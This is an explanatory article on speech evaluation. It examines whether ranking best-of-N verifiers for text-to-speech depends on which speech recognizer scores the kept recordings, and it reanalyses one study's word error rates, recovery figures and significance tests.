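# Same-family bias in automatic judging, and why the ranking of verifiers can change with the evaluator

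## What do the verifier and the evaluator do when speech is picked from several attempts?

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems turn written text into spoken audio. Current systems often produce speech that listeners cannot tell from a human recording, but they can still say the wrong words. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) describes four recurring failures: silence, a syllable repeated in a loop, a short phrase unrelated to the text, and a mispronounced rare word such as "otorhinolaryngologist".

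Human listeners can catch such mistakes, but listening tests are slow and expensive, so they are small. In *Accelerating Autoregressive Speech Synthesis Inference With Speech Speculative Decoding* (2025), for example, 30 raters each judged 10 samples. To check thousands of recordings, researchers use automatic speech recognition (ASR), the task of mapping a waveform to a string of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). A recognizer transcribes the synthetic audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text the system had to say. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) calls this the ASR round-trip and describes it as the standard test of whether a TTS system says the right words.

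### Counting the wrong words

The usual score for the comparison is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with the target text and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). It then divides the total by the number of words in the target (W):

WER = (S + D + I) / W

Suppose the target is "Phoebe left her old umbrella by the stile this morning", which has ten words, and the transcript is "fuby left her umbrella by the the style this morning". The transcript has two substitutions ("fuby" for "Phoebe" and "style" for "stile"), one deletion ("old") and one insertion (the second "the"). Four errors in ten words give a WER of 40%. A transcript with many extra words can have a WER above 100%, because the number of errors is divided by the number of words in the target. The character error rate (CER) counts errors in characters instead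 of words, so "style" for "stile" counts as one wrong letter rather than a whole wrong word.

Both odd spellings come from real transcripts. Borodin and colleagues synthesized sentences from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and ran three recognizers on the results. All three misheard "Phoebe" in every synthetic version. Two usually transcribed "stile" correctly, but the third mostly wrote "style", which sounds exactly the same. This raises the synthesizer's WER even though the audio did not cause the error. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list this among the main limits of the test, since the score includes the recognizer's errors as well as the synthesizer's.

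### Picking the best attempt

Many TTS systems start from random noise or make random choices as they generate, so the same text yields slightly different audio each time. One attempt may skip a word that the next says clearly. In best-of-N, the system generates N candidates for one text and keeps the one that a recognizer transcribes most accurately. Kokoro-82M, a small deterministic system, gives identical audio on every run, which leaves nothing to choose from, so Borodin and colleagues used four voices to get four versions of each sentence.

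Two roles matter in an experiment of this kind. The verifier is the model whose score decides which candidate the system keeps. The evaluator is the model whose score the researchers report as the quality of what the system kept. With three candidates for the umbrella sentence, the procedure runs like this:

1. The TTS system generates three recordings of the sentence.
2. The verifier transcribes all three, and a program computes a WER for each.
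3. The system keeps the recording with the lowest WER and discards the other two.
4. The evaluator transcribes the kept recording, and the WER of that transcript goes into the results.

The invented scores below include the evaluator's scores for the discarded recordings, which a paper on best-of-N would not normally need.

| Candidate | WER of the verifier's transcript | WER of the evaluator's transcript |
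|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

The verifier's transcript of candidate 2 is perfect, so the system keeps candidate 2 and the researchers report a WER of 20%. Candidate 3 would have been the better choice by the evaluator's scores. Nobody has listened to either recording, so we don't know which is better.

How well did the verifier choose? Without any selection the system would have delivered candidate 1, at 40%. Had the evaluator done the picking itself, the system would have delivered candidate 3, at 10%. The difference of 30 percentage points is the oracle headroom, the most that any verifier could gain on these recordings under this evaluator. Recovery is the share of the headroom that the verifier's pick achieves, with all three error rates taken from the evaluator's transcripts:

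Recovery = (WER of first candidate − WER of kept candidate) / (WER of first candidate − lowest WER among the candidates)

In the example this gives (40 − 20) / (40 − 10), or 67%. A verifier that kept candidate 1 would recover nothing, and in a set where a later candidate was worse than the first, picking that candidate would make the recovery negative. A verifier that ranked the candidates exactly as the evaluator does would recover 100%, even if both transcribed badly. The name "oracle" is therefore generous, because the oracle's choice is based entirely on the evaluator's transcripts and not on what a listener would hear. Some of the headroom is also luck, because the lowest of three scores will sometimes belong to a recording that the evaluator transcribed well by chance.

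Real headroom is much smaller than in the toy example. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, measured it on 1,127 test sentences synthesized with F5-TTS, an openly available system. With three candidates per sentence, their main evaluator measured a WER of 2.04% for the first candidates and 1.42% for the oracle's picks, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points. Their verifiers chose by the sum of WER and CER, which can separate two candidates with the same number of wrong words. Jurafsky and Martin put the WER of strong recognizers at about 1.4% on the clean part of LibriSpeech, which is human speech. The figures come from different recognizers and do not match exactly, but they suggest that a good part of the errors an evaluator counts at this level may be its own mistakes.

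### The recognizers and their conventions

Yu and Kang's experiments use four kinds of recognizer as verifiers and evaluators. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Distil-Whisper is a smaller, faster version of Whisper, trained on transcripts that Whisper produced (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, *Distil-Whisper*, 2023). Facebook AI's wav2vec 2.0 learns first from audio without transcripts and then from transcribed speech (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, *wav2vec 2.0*, 2020). HuBERT closely follows the architecture of wav2vec 2.0 but learns from a different training task (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, *HuBERT*, 2021).

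Models that share a name or architecture form a family. Whisper and Distil-Whisper are one family, and the wav2vec 2.0 models of various sizes are another. Yu and Kang count HuBERT as a third, although it draws on wav2vec 2.0 and so is less clearly a separate family than Whisper is.

Recognizers can also write the same words differently, such as "25" and "twenty-five", and WER counts the difference as an error. Asaria and colleagues found a WER of about 15% on prompts with numbers and dates, mostly from such differences, and abandoned WER as a measure for those prompts. The common remedy is to normalize both texts before comparing them, by rewriting contractions, spacing and the like in one standard form. When Radford and colleagues did this, WER fell by up to 50% on several datasets. They warned that their rules could suit Whisper's style better than that of other recognizers, because they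 had developed the normalizer by looking for places where harmless differences raised Whisper's WER. Yu and Kang avoided this particular bias by applying the default rules of F5-TTS to every transcript instead of Whisper's normalizer.

### Why the evaluator should be a different model

In some studies, a single recognizer does both jobs. Asaria and colleagues counted an attempt as a catastrophic failure if it was nearly silent or if its Whisper transcript had a WER above 50%. On a set of deliberately hard prompts, 26.9% of single attempts failed. When they counted a prompt as failed only if all its candidates failed, the rate dropped to 3.8% with three candidates, and no failures were observed with four. In the terms used above, this is an oracle result, because the same test is used to reject bad candidates and to measure success.

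The study describes its best-of-N figures as upper bounds because the verifier needs the target text. That seems the lesser problem, since the target text is the TTS system's input and is always available. The more serious problem is that the same test both picks the recordings and scores them. This probably does little harm when the failures are as obvious as silence, which almost any recognizer would notice. It matters much more when two good recordings differ by one doubtful word.

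Selection can also improve the score it uses and little else. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (2025) reports this in a related task, restoring detail in low-resolution audio. A verifier based on WER improved WER but brought limited gains on other measures. Once the search went beyond roughly 8 to 16 candidates, verifiers that selected for pleasant sound or likeness to the speaker stopped improving WER and sometimes made it worse. The paper's term for this is verifier hacking, in which the search fits the verifier's quirks at the expense of overall quality. A separate evaluator is the obvious protection, provided it does not share those quirks.

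### Three relations under one name

"Same-family bias" can refer to three different pairs of models, and evidence about one pair does not simply carry over to the others.

A language model acting as a judge may grade an answer written by another model from the same family. The judge may give extra marks for a familiar style, but this bias is hard to establish because the other model may also have written the better answer.

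The pair may instead be a generator and a verifier. A verifier scores a language model's candidate outputs and helps to select the best one (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*). If the two come from the same model family, the verifier may share the flaw that led the generator to a wrong solution, and so approve it. An independent evaluator would expose this bad selection.

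In the speech experiments, the verifier and the evaluator are the related pair, and both are speech recognizers. F5-TTS made every recording, and the verifier chose which ones the evaluator scored. Because neither recognizer wrote the sentence or produced the audio, a same-family advantage has to arise through the choice. The verifier discards recordings that it transcribes badly. If a related evaluator tends to make errors on those same recordings, the remaining ones will score well with both, whether or not they sound better to anyone else. An independent evaluator's scores would not include that advantage.

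Speech is a comparatively clean case to study because all verifiers can choose from the same recordings and all evaluators can transcribe them. An experimenter can therefore hold the audio fixed and change only the recognizer. Yu and Kang call their result the speech analogue of self-bias in language-model judges. In both cases, scores are inflated when the two models are related, but the bias arises differently. A language-model judge reads text that the related model wrote, while a speech evaluator transcribes recordings that the related verifier only selected.

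Training can link the verifier and the evaluator again. Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned a TTS model on the recordings that had passed their recognizer's check. The failure rate of single attempts on hard prompts, again scored from Whisper transcripts, fell from 19.9% to between 8% and 10%. The fine-tuned model may have learned to produce speech that suits the recognizer as well as speech that is clearer, and the score cannot distinguish these effects.

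### What depends on the choice of evaluator

Yu and Kang report that best-of-N lowers WER by 10% to 30% of its original value in published work. For a system that starts at 2%, that is 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, and the differences between verifiers are smaller still, so a small bias in an evaluator's scores toward a related verifier is enough to decide the ranking. Published work uses wav2vec 2.0, Whisper and distilled versions of Whisper as verifiers, usually with one fixed evaluator, and Yu and Kang found that the preferred verifier changed with the evaluator. Developers who see only scores from Whisper could therefore choose a verifier from the Whisper family, generate several recordings of every sentence, and end up with speech that is no clearer to their listeners than another verifier would have picked.

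## Does the best verifier change when another recognizer does the scoring?

At a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, Yu and Kang of KAIST presented the most direct test of this question so far. They generated one set of recordings, had several verifiers choose from it, and scored every verifier's choices with recognizers from three families. Since the recordings stayed the same, a change in the ranking can only come from the evaluator. The change could reflect a consistent tendency to score certain recordings higher or a few chance errors in the transcripts, and the published figures make it hard to tell which.

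### How the experiment worked

In this test, F5-TTS receives about three seconds of a speaker's voice and the text of a different sentence, and produces a recording of that sentence in the same voice. The 1,127 sentences come from LibriSpeech-PC, a version of the LibriSpeech audiobook corpus with punctuation and capital letters, and take between 4 and 10 seconds to read. Yu and Kang had F5-TTS generate ten recordings of each sentence, or 11,270 in all, each in 32 steps from fresh random noise.

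They then ran best-of-N with three, five and ten candidates, always using the first N of the ten. Three recognizers served as single verifiers:

- w2v2-base, a small wav2vec 2.0 model with 95 million parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training)
- distil-sm, a small Distil-Whisper model with 166 million parameters
- distil-v3, a large Distil-Whisper model with 756 million parameters

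When several candidates have perfect transcripts, their WER and CER sum to zero, so a verifier cannot use the sum to choose between them. Yu and Kang do not say how they broke such ties.

The evaluators were a large wav2vec 2.0 model, a large HuBERT model and Whisper large-v3, which is the standard evaluator for F5-TTS. Yu and Kang also list distil-sm as an evaluator but don't include its scores in their error-rate tables.

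### The result with three candidates

The table gives the WER in percent for each verifier's choices, with the lowest in each column in bold. The first row is F5-TTS without selection.

| Verifier | Whisper evaluator | wav2vec 2.0 evaluator | HuBERT evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | 1.52 | 1.92 |
| w2v2-base | 1.99 | **1.41** | **1.74** |
| distil-sm | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| distil-v3 | **1.88** | 1.45 | **1.74** |

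The verifier distil-v3 ranks first when Whisper does the scoring, w2v2-base ranks first when wav2vec 2.0 does, and the two are level under HuBERT.

However, only w2v2-base and distil-v3 change places. Under every evaluator, all three verifiers improve on unselected speech and distil-sm comes last. It trails w2v2-base even under the Whisper evaluator, which belongs to the same family as distil-sm but not w2v2-base.

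Distil-v3 also has eight times as many parameters as w2v2-base, and larger recognizers usually transcribe better, so it might have won under the Whisper evaluator without any family bias. Its loss under the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator is more surprising. The ranking reverses only if distil-v3 wins under one evaluator and loses under the other, so the claim of a reversal depends on a gap of 0.04 percentage points, between 1.41% and 1.45%.

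### The result with five and ten candidates

With more candidates, Yu and Kang report single-verifier results only for w2v2-base and distil-v3.

| Evaluator | Candidates | w2v2-base | distil-v3 | Lower WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 5 | 2.20 | 1.80 | distil-v3 by 0.40 |
| Whisper | 10 | 1.98 | 1.72 | distil-v3 by 0.26 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5 | 1.41 | 1.48 | w2v2-base by 0.07 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.44 | w2v2-base by 0.04 |
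| HuBERT | 5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | tie |
| HuBERT | 10 | 1.72 | 1.68 | distil-v3 by 0.04 |

The better verifier under Whisper scoring differs from the better one under wav2vec 2.0 scoring with three, five and ten candidates. These three comparisons overlap heavily, because the set of five contains the first three candidates and the set of ten contains the first five. A few unusual recordings near the start can influence all three, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent comparisons would be.

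With ten candidates, distil-v3 beats w2v2-base by 0.04 points under the HuBERT evaluator and loses to it by the same margin under the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator. If that margin is enough to call w2v2-base the better verifier under wav2vec 2.0, it also makes distil-v3 the better one under HuBERT. HuBERT's architecture is close to that of wav2vec 2.0, so if evaluators simply favored related recognizers, w2v2-base should have led under HuBERT too.

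Averaging over the evaluators does not show which verifier is better either. With ten candidates, distil-v3 has a mean WER of 1.61% across the three evaluators and w2v2-base has 1.70%. The whole difference comes from the Whisper evaluator, since both verifiers average 1.56% across the other two.

### How many words is 0.04 points?

Yu and Kang do not give the number of words in their test set. At a reading speed of two to three words a second, a recording of 4 to 10 seconds would contain 8 to 30 words. If the average is 20, the test set has about 22,500 words. The wav2vec 2.0 evaluator would then count roughly 318 errors in the recordings that w2v2-base chose and 327 in those that distil-v3 chose, a difference of nine words. When Whisper does the scoring, distil-v3 leads by about 25 words with three candidates and 59 with ten.

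These conversions are approximate because an error in a short sentence affects the score more than an error in a long one. Hugging Face's *eval_librispeech_test_clean.py*, a public copy of the F5-TTS scoring script, calculates a WER for each sentence and then averages them. A gap of 0.04 points could come from nine errors in twenty-word sentences, or from a single recording in which the evaluator got 45% of the words wrong. Rounding adds uncertainty too, since the true gap could be anywhere between 0.03 and 0.05 points, or between about seven and eleven words.

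Most of the 1,127 sentences probably don't affect the comparison. At these error rates, the average sentence has about 0.3 errors, so most transcripts must be perfect. The two verifiers will also often keep the same recording, which gets the same score for both. The gap has to come from sentences where the verifiers kept different recordings and the evaluator scored them differently. Yu and Kang do not report how many such sentences there were.

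Scores can change even when the audio doesn't. Whisper's WER for the unselected recordings is 2.06% in one place and 2.04% in another, which Yu and Kang attribute to the way Whisper processes recordings in batches. HuBERT's figure also changes, from 1.92% to 1.94%, but they don't explain why. The wav2vec 2.0 figure is 1.52% both times, so this kind of noise may not affect the nine words. But it makes distil-v3's advantage under HuBERT, also 0.04 points, harder to trust.

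### What the significance tests compare

Yu and Kang used a paired permutation test to find out whether selection helped. Each sentence has two scores from the Whisper evaluator, one for the unselected recording and one for the verifier's choice. If selection made no difference, it would not matter which score had which label. The test therefore swaps the two labels at random within each sentence and recalculates the average difference, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the real one, so a small p-value means that chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

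With three candidates, the p-value was 0.030 for distil-v3, 0.31 for w2v2-base and 0.93 for distil-sm. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only distil-v3 significantly improved on unselected speech. This does not show that distil-v3 is better than w2v2-base, because two verifiers with almost the same scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A test of one verifier against the other would have to swap labels between their two sets of scores. Yu and Kang report no such test under any evaluator, so no significance test supports the reversal.

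One reported result allows a rough estimate of the chance variation. Under the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator, a combination of two verifiers lowered WER by 0.12 points with five candidates (p = 0.022). That p-value usually corresponds to about 2.3 standard errors, so one standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the result, would be about 0.05 points. Two verifiers may agree with each other more often than either agrees with no selection, which would reduce the noise in the gap between them. But if the noise is similar, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.04 points, and the gap of 0.07 points with five candidates is not convincing either.

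The pattern of winners is also weak evidence by itself. If the two verifiers were equally good and each evaluator ranked them independently at random, there would be a one in four chance that the Whisper evaluator ranked distil-v3 first and the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator ranked w2v2-base first.

Distil-v3's lead under Whisper looks more solid, at least with ten candidates. That lead is 0.26 points, and the p-values for three candidates imply a standard error of only 0.07 to 0.08 points under the same evaluator. The figures therefore better support a weaker claim than a reversal: distil-v3 has a clear advantage under Whisper, but there is almost no difference under the other two evaluators.

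The p-values warrant some caution because Yu and Kang report them twice for the same settings with three candidates, and the two sets differ even though the error rates are identical.

| Verifier | WER under Whisper | p-value in the main results | p-value in the results for different N |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2v2-base | 1.99 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| distil-v3 | 1.88 | 0.030 | below 0.001 |

Yu and Kang describe both as results of a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, with 10,000 permutations. A one-sided test would roughly halve the value of 0.31 to about 0.16, still far from 0.05. Repeating the random swaps would normally change the 0.31 by no more than about 0.01. They do not explain the mismatch. The mismatch matters for their statement that distil-v3 is the only single verifier with a significant improvement, because w2v2-base is right at the threshold in the second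 set.

The missing test would need no new recordings. A permutation test between two verifiers requires only their scores for each sentence, which a later version of the F5-TTS scoring script on Hugging Face saves to a file.

### The jump at five candidates

Under Whisper, w2v2-base's choices had a WER of 1.99% with three candidates, 2.20% with five and 1.98% with ten. The five-candidate result is worse than no selection. The improvement from five to ten candidates doesn't fit Yu and Kang's suggestion that more candidates expose a penalty for verifiers from outside the evaluator's family, because WER should then have stayed the same or risen. Between three and five candidates, WER also stayed at 1.41% under wav2vec 2.0 and rose only from 1.74% to 1.75% under HuBERT.

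A few very bad transcripts are a more likely explanation. Because the score is an average over sentences, a rise of 0.21 points equals about 2.4 sentences with every word wrong. A single transcript could cause the whole rise if the recognizer repeated a phrase many times, since the WER of a sentence has no upper limit. With ten candidates, the verifier may have picked a different recording of that sentence.

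The p-value of 0.97 fits the explanation well. Almost every round of random swaps gave a difference at least as large as the real one, which was 0.14 points. That would be strange if many sentences had each become slightly worse, but it could happen if one sentence became much worse while many others improved a little. In the real data, the small improvements would cancel part of the large error. After random swaps, they would mostly cancel one another, so the total difference would usually be larger. Only the scores of the individual sentences could confirm this, but if it is right, about half of distil-v3's 0.40-point lead with five candidates comes from one or two transcripts.

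### From "reverse" to "vary substantially"

In the abstract on the ICML website, Yu and Kang write that verifier rankings "reverse" across the Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT evaluators. In the abstract of the current version, they write that the rankings "vary substantially", although the results section still describes a reversal between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The new wording is closer to the figures, because the Whisper ranking of the two main verifiers never reversed under HuBERT. The two tied with three and five candidates, and distil-v3 scored better with ten.

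### Other recordings and other recognizers

Yu and Kang tested one TTS system on one corpus of clearly read audiobook sentences, and they list both as limits. They also used no recognizer from a fourth family, such as Parakeet or Canary, and no human listeners. Automatic measures of naturalness and similarity to the speaker barely changed with selection, so they cannot show which verifier selected the better speech. Without listeners, nobody knows whether F5-TTS mispronounced the nine words or the evaluator mistranscribed them.

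The experiment also used only one set of candidates. Its baseline WER of 2.06% is 0.36 points below the 2.42% that F5-TTS's developers reported as an average over several runs. Yu and Kang attribute this difference to using a single run. Much of the variation between runs should cancel out when comparing verifiers, because they all chose from the same recordings, but a new set of candidates could still change or remove a gap of 0.04 points.

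*Read My Lips* (2026), a study of lip reading, ran a similar check and found no change in the ranking of its 15 methods. It scored them on 1,365 stretches of noisy speech, first with Whisper as the evaluator and then with Parakeet, and kept the generated audio and the selection decisions the same, as in Yu and Kang's experiment. Five of the methods produce text directly, so a new evaluator could not change their scores.

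The gaps between methods were also far larger. The study's own method had a WER of 27.2% under Whisper and 28.8% under Parakeet, while a competing method based on SAM Audio had 67.1% and 67.2%. A shift of one or two points between evaluators cannot close a gap of about 40, but it would be many times larger than any difference between Yu and Kang's verifiers. The two results are therefore compatible, and a stable ranking of very different methods is little evidence that a ranking of almost equally good verifiers would be stable too.

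*Read My Lips* also treats a close result more carefully than Yu and Kang do. In a test on silenced speech, its method and a rival, USR 2.0, differed by 2.5 points. The confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, ran from −1.7 to +7.0 points. Because that range includes zero, the study called the comparison a tie. Yu and Kang give no such interval for the difference between w2v2-base and distil-v3.

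Nobody appears to have published a replication since July 2026. Borodin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that best-of-N results depend on the evaluator's family, but they did not test this themselves. Their own experiment, on rare words, uses one recognizer as the verifier throughout and two others only to check its transcripts.

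## Do verifiers score better under evaluators of their own family?

Distil-v3 and w2v2-base each beat the other when the evaluator comes from their own family, as expected if there is a same-family advantage. Distil-sm doesn't fit this pattern, because it also belongs to the Whisper family, but the speech it selects scores no better than unselected speech under the Whisper evaluator.

### Recovery with three candidates

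Evaluators count different numbers of errors in the same recordings, so a gain of 0.1 points can mean more under one evaluator than under another. Recovery, the share of the oracle headroom that a verifier achieves, puts the gains on a common scale. Yu and Kang report these values for three candidates:

| Verifier | Whisper evaluator | wav2vec 2.0 evaluator | HuBERT evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2v2-base | 7.9% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
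| distil-sm | 0.0% | 6.8% | 22.6% |
| distil-v3 | 26.0% | 18.2% | 27.1% |

With Whisper as the evaluator, distil-v3 recovers 3.3 times as much as w2v2-base. With wav2vec 2.0, w2v2-base recovers 1.4 times as much as distil-v3. Yu and Kang put the same-family advantage at two to three times in the abstract on the ICML website, but neither ratio falls in that range. Averaging gives a ratio of two, because the two same-family pairs recover 26% on average and the two cross-family pairs 13%. In the abstract of the current version, they write only "considerably more".

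That average uses only four of the nine pairs in the table. Over all nine, the three same-family pairs recover 17.4% on average and the other six recover 18.3%, so the same-family advantage disappears. This comparison isn't fair either, because every verifier recovers a lot under HuBERT and none belongs to its family. Even distil-v3 and w2v2-base recover slightly more under HuBERT than under their own relatives.

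The ratio of 3.3 is also sensitive to small changes in the baseline, because w2v2-base gains only 0.05 percentage points under Whisper. That gain assumes a WER of 2.04% for unselected speech. Elsewhere in the study, the WER for the same recordings under Whisper is 2.06%. Using that figure, the gains become 0.07 and 0.18 points and the ratio drops to 2.6. With five candidates, w2v2-base does worse than no selection, so its recovery is negative and the ratio is meaningless.

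### Separating family from strength and strictness

A verifier can score well without any family bias, either because it picks good recordings or because the evaluator is lenient with everyone. The same problem arises with language models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Its results form a grid of judges and selectors, in which some judges are harsher overall and some selectors choose better overall. The selectors that did well with all judges also did well when they judged themselves, so part of their apparent self-preference was good selection.

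A difference of differences removes both effects. For distil-v3 and w2v2-base with three candidates, it takes three steps:

1. Under the Whisper evaluator, subtract distil-v3's WER from that of w2v2-base: 1.99 − 1.88 = 0.11. Both scores come from the same evaluator, so its general strictness cancels out.
2. Do the same under the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator: 1.41 − 1.45 = −0.04. The minus sign means that distil-v3 is behind.
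3. Subtract the second result from the first: 0.11 − (−0.04) = 0.15. If distil-v3 picks better recordings in general, that raises its lead under both evaluators equally and cancels out here.

In symbols, let q be the true lead of distil-v3 in the quality of its choices. Let a be the extra credit that distil-v3 gets from Whisper, and b the extra credit that w2v2-base gets from the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator. Then:

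Lead under Whisper = q + a = 0.11

Lead under wav2vec 2.0 = q − b = −0.04

Difference = a + b = 0.15

The result is the sum of two advantages, which average 0.075 points. The two equations have three unknowns, so they don't determine how the total divides between the evaluators or which verifier is better. If the advantages are equal, distil-v3 is truly better by 0.035 points, but if only Whisper favors the verifier from its own family, w2v2-base is better by 0.04 points.

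HuBERT scores the two verifiers equally. If it were neutral, q would be zero and most of the advantage would be Whisper's, 0.11 points against 0.04. But its neutrality is doubtful because its design is close to that of wav2vec 2.0.

The same calculation works for five and ten candidates.

| Candidates | Lead of distil-v3 under Whisper | Lead of distil-v3 under wav2vec 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
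| 3 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.30 |

All three differences are positive, and most of each comes from the Whisper evaluator. The value for five candidates is probably too high, because one or two terrible transcripts likely account for about half of the 0.40-point lead. Without them, the difference would probably be nearer 0.27.

This calculation uses Yu and Kang's published averages, but they did not make it themselves, and it has no error bar. Their p-values imply standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08 points under Whisper and about 0.05 under wav2vec 2.0, which combine to about 0.09 if they are independent. The difference of 0.15 would then be less than two standard errors from zero, and the difference of 0.30 with ten candidates would be more than three. This is a rough guide, and a proper test would need the scores for each sentence.

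The result also holds for recovery, which allows for the possibility that a strict evaluator might enlarge every gap between scores instead of adding the same amount to each score. Under Whisper, distil-v3 leads by 18.1 percentage points of recovery, but under wav2vec 2.0 it trails by 7.9, a difference of 26.0 points.

A harder problem is that the calculation detects any special match between a verifier and an evaluator, whatever its cause. Distil-v3 and Whisper large-v3 are from the same family, but both are also large recognizers, and they might agree because they detect faults that a small recognizer misses. *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) use larger statistical models to separate family bias from quality in language-model judges. The speech study has too few recognizers for that, although distil-sm provides a partial check.

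### The relative that gained nothing

Sharing a family with the evaluator is not enough for a verifier to score well. The verifier distil-sm belongs to the Whisper family, but it recovers 0.0% under Whisper, compared with 6.8% under wav2vec 2.0 and 22.6% under HuBERT. General weakness as a verifier doesn't explain this pattern, because distil-sm comes close to the other two verifiers under HuBERT.

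With distil-sm, the difference of differences can also be computed within one family. Distil-v3 leads distil-sm by 0.16 points under Whisper and by 0.05 under wav2vec 2.0, a difference of 0.11. If Whisper raised the score of every model in its family by the same amount, that increase would cancel out and the difference would be near zero.

Distil-sm trails w2v2-base, which belongs to a different family, by 0.05 points under Whisper and by 0.09 under wav2vec 2.0, a difference of only 0.04. The remaining 0.11 of the original 0.15, nearly three quarters of what looked like a family advantage, comes from the contrast between two members of the same family. Rounding alone could move either the 0.04 or the 0.11 by up to 0.02, and the sampling error is larger.

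Both distil-v3 and distil-sm belong to the Whisper family, but distil-v3 is much more closely related to the evaluator, Whisper large-v3. Gandhi and colleagues built distil-v3 by copying large-v3's encoder, the part that turns audio into an internal representation, and leaving the encoder unchanged while they trained the rest on transcripts that large-v3 had produced. For distil-sm, they copied the encoder of a much smaller model, Whisper small.en, and used transcripts from the older large-v2.

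Distil-v3 is therefore much more closely related to the evaluator. It is also more accurate, with a WER of 2.4% on the clean validation part of LibriSpeech, compared with 3.4% for distil-sm. Either fact could explain why Whisper scores distil-v3's choices better, and this experiment cannot separate them. Testing a verifier as accurate as distil-v3 but with no connection to Whisper would help.

Distil-sm's measured recovery of zero is uncertain. The standard error under Whisper is 0.07 to 0.08 points, or about 12 percentage points of recovery, so the true recovery could be 20%. The result still shows that a verifier from the evaluator's family doesn't always get a better score, though distil-sm may get a small bonus that its other weaknesses offset.

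### What the oracle measures

In some tasks the oracle has access to the right answer. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines recovery for problems with correct and incorrect answers. The oracle succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct, so low recovery means that the selector often failed to choose a correct candidate when there was one.

In the speech experiment, the oracle is the evaluator itself, so the evaluator both makes the choice and produces the transcript used as proof that the choice was good. The same problem arises in search engines. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) cites a warning that if one model both retrieves documents and judges their relevance, its score would be inflated, "possibly with perfect performance".

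Suppose F5-TTS makes three flawless recordings of the sentence about Phoebe's umbrella. The evaluator transcribes "stile" as "style" in the first two and gets every word right in the third. The WERs are 10%, 10% and 0%, so the oracle keeps the third recording and the headroom is 10 percentage points. None of that headroom reflects a difference in the speech, because the two words sound the same.

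A perfect human listener would have no reason to prefer any of the three, and would recover a third of the headroom on average by choosing at random. A verifier that happened to misspell the same two recordings would recover all of it.

The listener can do even worse. If F5-TTS mispronounces a word in the third recording and the evaluator guesses the right word from the context, the listener would reject the recording that the oracle keeps.

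Borodin and colleagues used their main recognizer, OWSM v3.1, to select the version of each sentence in which it missed the fewest words. They then counted the missed words in two ways. The first count used OWSM alone, which makes it an oracle result. The second counted a word as missed only if OWSM, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 all missed it.

| Synthesizer and corpus | Missed words by OWSM's count, before and after selection | Missed words after the cross-check, before and after selection | Share of OWSM's gain that remains |
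|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, LibriSpeech | 1.51% → 0.71% | 0.63% → 0.38% | 31% |
| Kokoro, LibriSpeech | 2.26% → 0.80% | 0.43% → 0.32% | 8% |
| F5-TTS, FLEURS (another corpus of read speech) | 2.56% → 1.62% | 1.11% → 0.76% | 37% |

The last column is calculated from their figures. For F5-TTS on LibriSpeech, selection lowers OWSM's count by 0.80 percentage points but the cross-checked count by only 0.25. Borodin and colleagues note that selection removes some of OWSM's own errors as well as the synthesizer's.

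The shares measure real improvement only approximately. The cross-check can count a mispronounced word as correct if any recognizer recovers it from context, which would hide a real gain. But the cross-check also includes OWSM, so an OWSM transcript that is correct by chance lowers the second count too.

Random evaluator errors also add headroom. Suppose all the recordings are equally good, but the evaluator randomly gets one difficult word wrong in 30% of them. The first candidate then fails 30% of the time. With three candidates, the oracle fails only if the evaluator gets the word wrong in all three, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The difference is more than 27 points of headroom, even though no recording is better than another, and more candidates would increase it further.

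Rahman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle headroom without signal*, found an extreme case of this when estimating heart rates from thermal video of faces. They had 168 estimates for every ten seconds of video, and the oracle kept the one closest to the true heart rate. Its average error was 0.91 beats per minute, compared with 8.61 for always guessing 74.6. That gap looks like a lot of headroom for a better selector.

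But the estimates contained almost no information about the pulse. The closest of K random guesses spread evenly over a range misses by about the width of the range divided by 2(K + 1). For 168 guesses between 45 and 180 beats, that is 0.40 beats, a smaller error than the real oracle's. When Rahman and colleagues took 24 estimates from a different recording, usually of the same person, the oracle's error was 4.62 beats, compared with 4.61 for 24 estimates from the correct recording.

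Speech recognizers are far more informative than that, so some of the headroom must be real. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the real part in robotics. The usual oracle tries each of a simulated robot's candidate movements once and keeps the best outcome, but some movements succeed only because the steps after them happen to go well.

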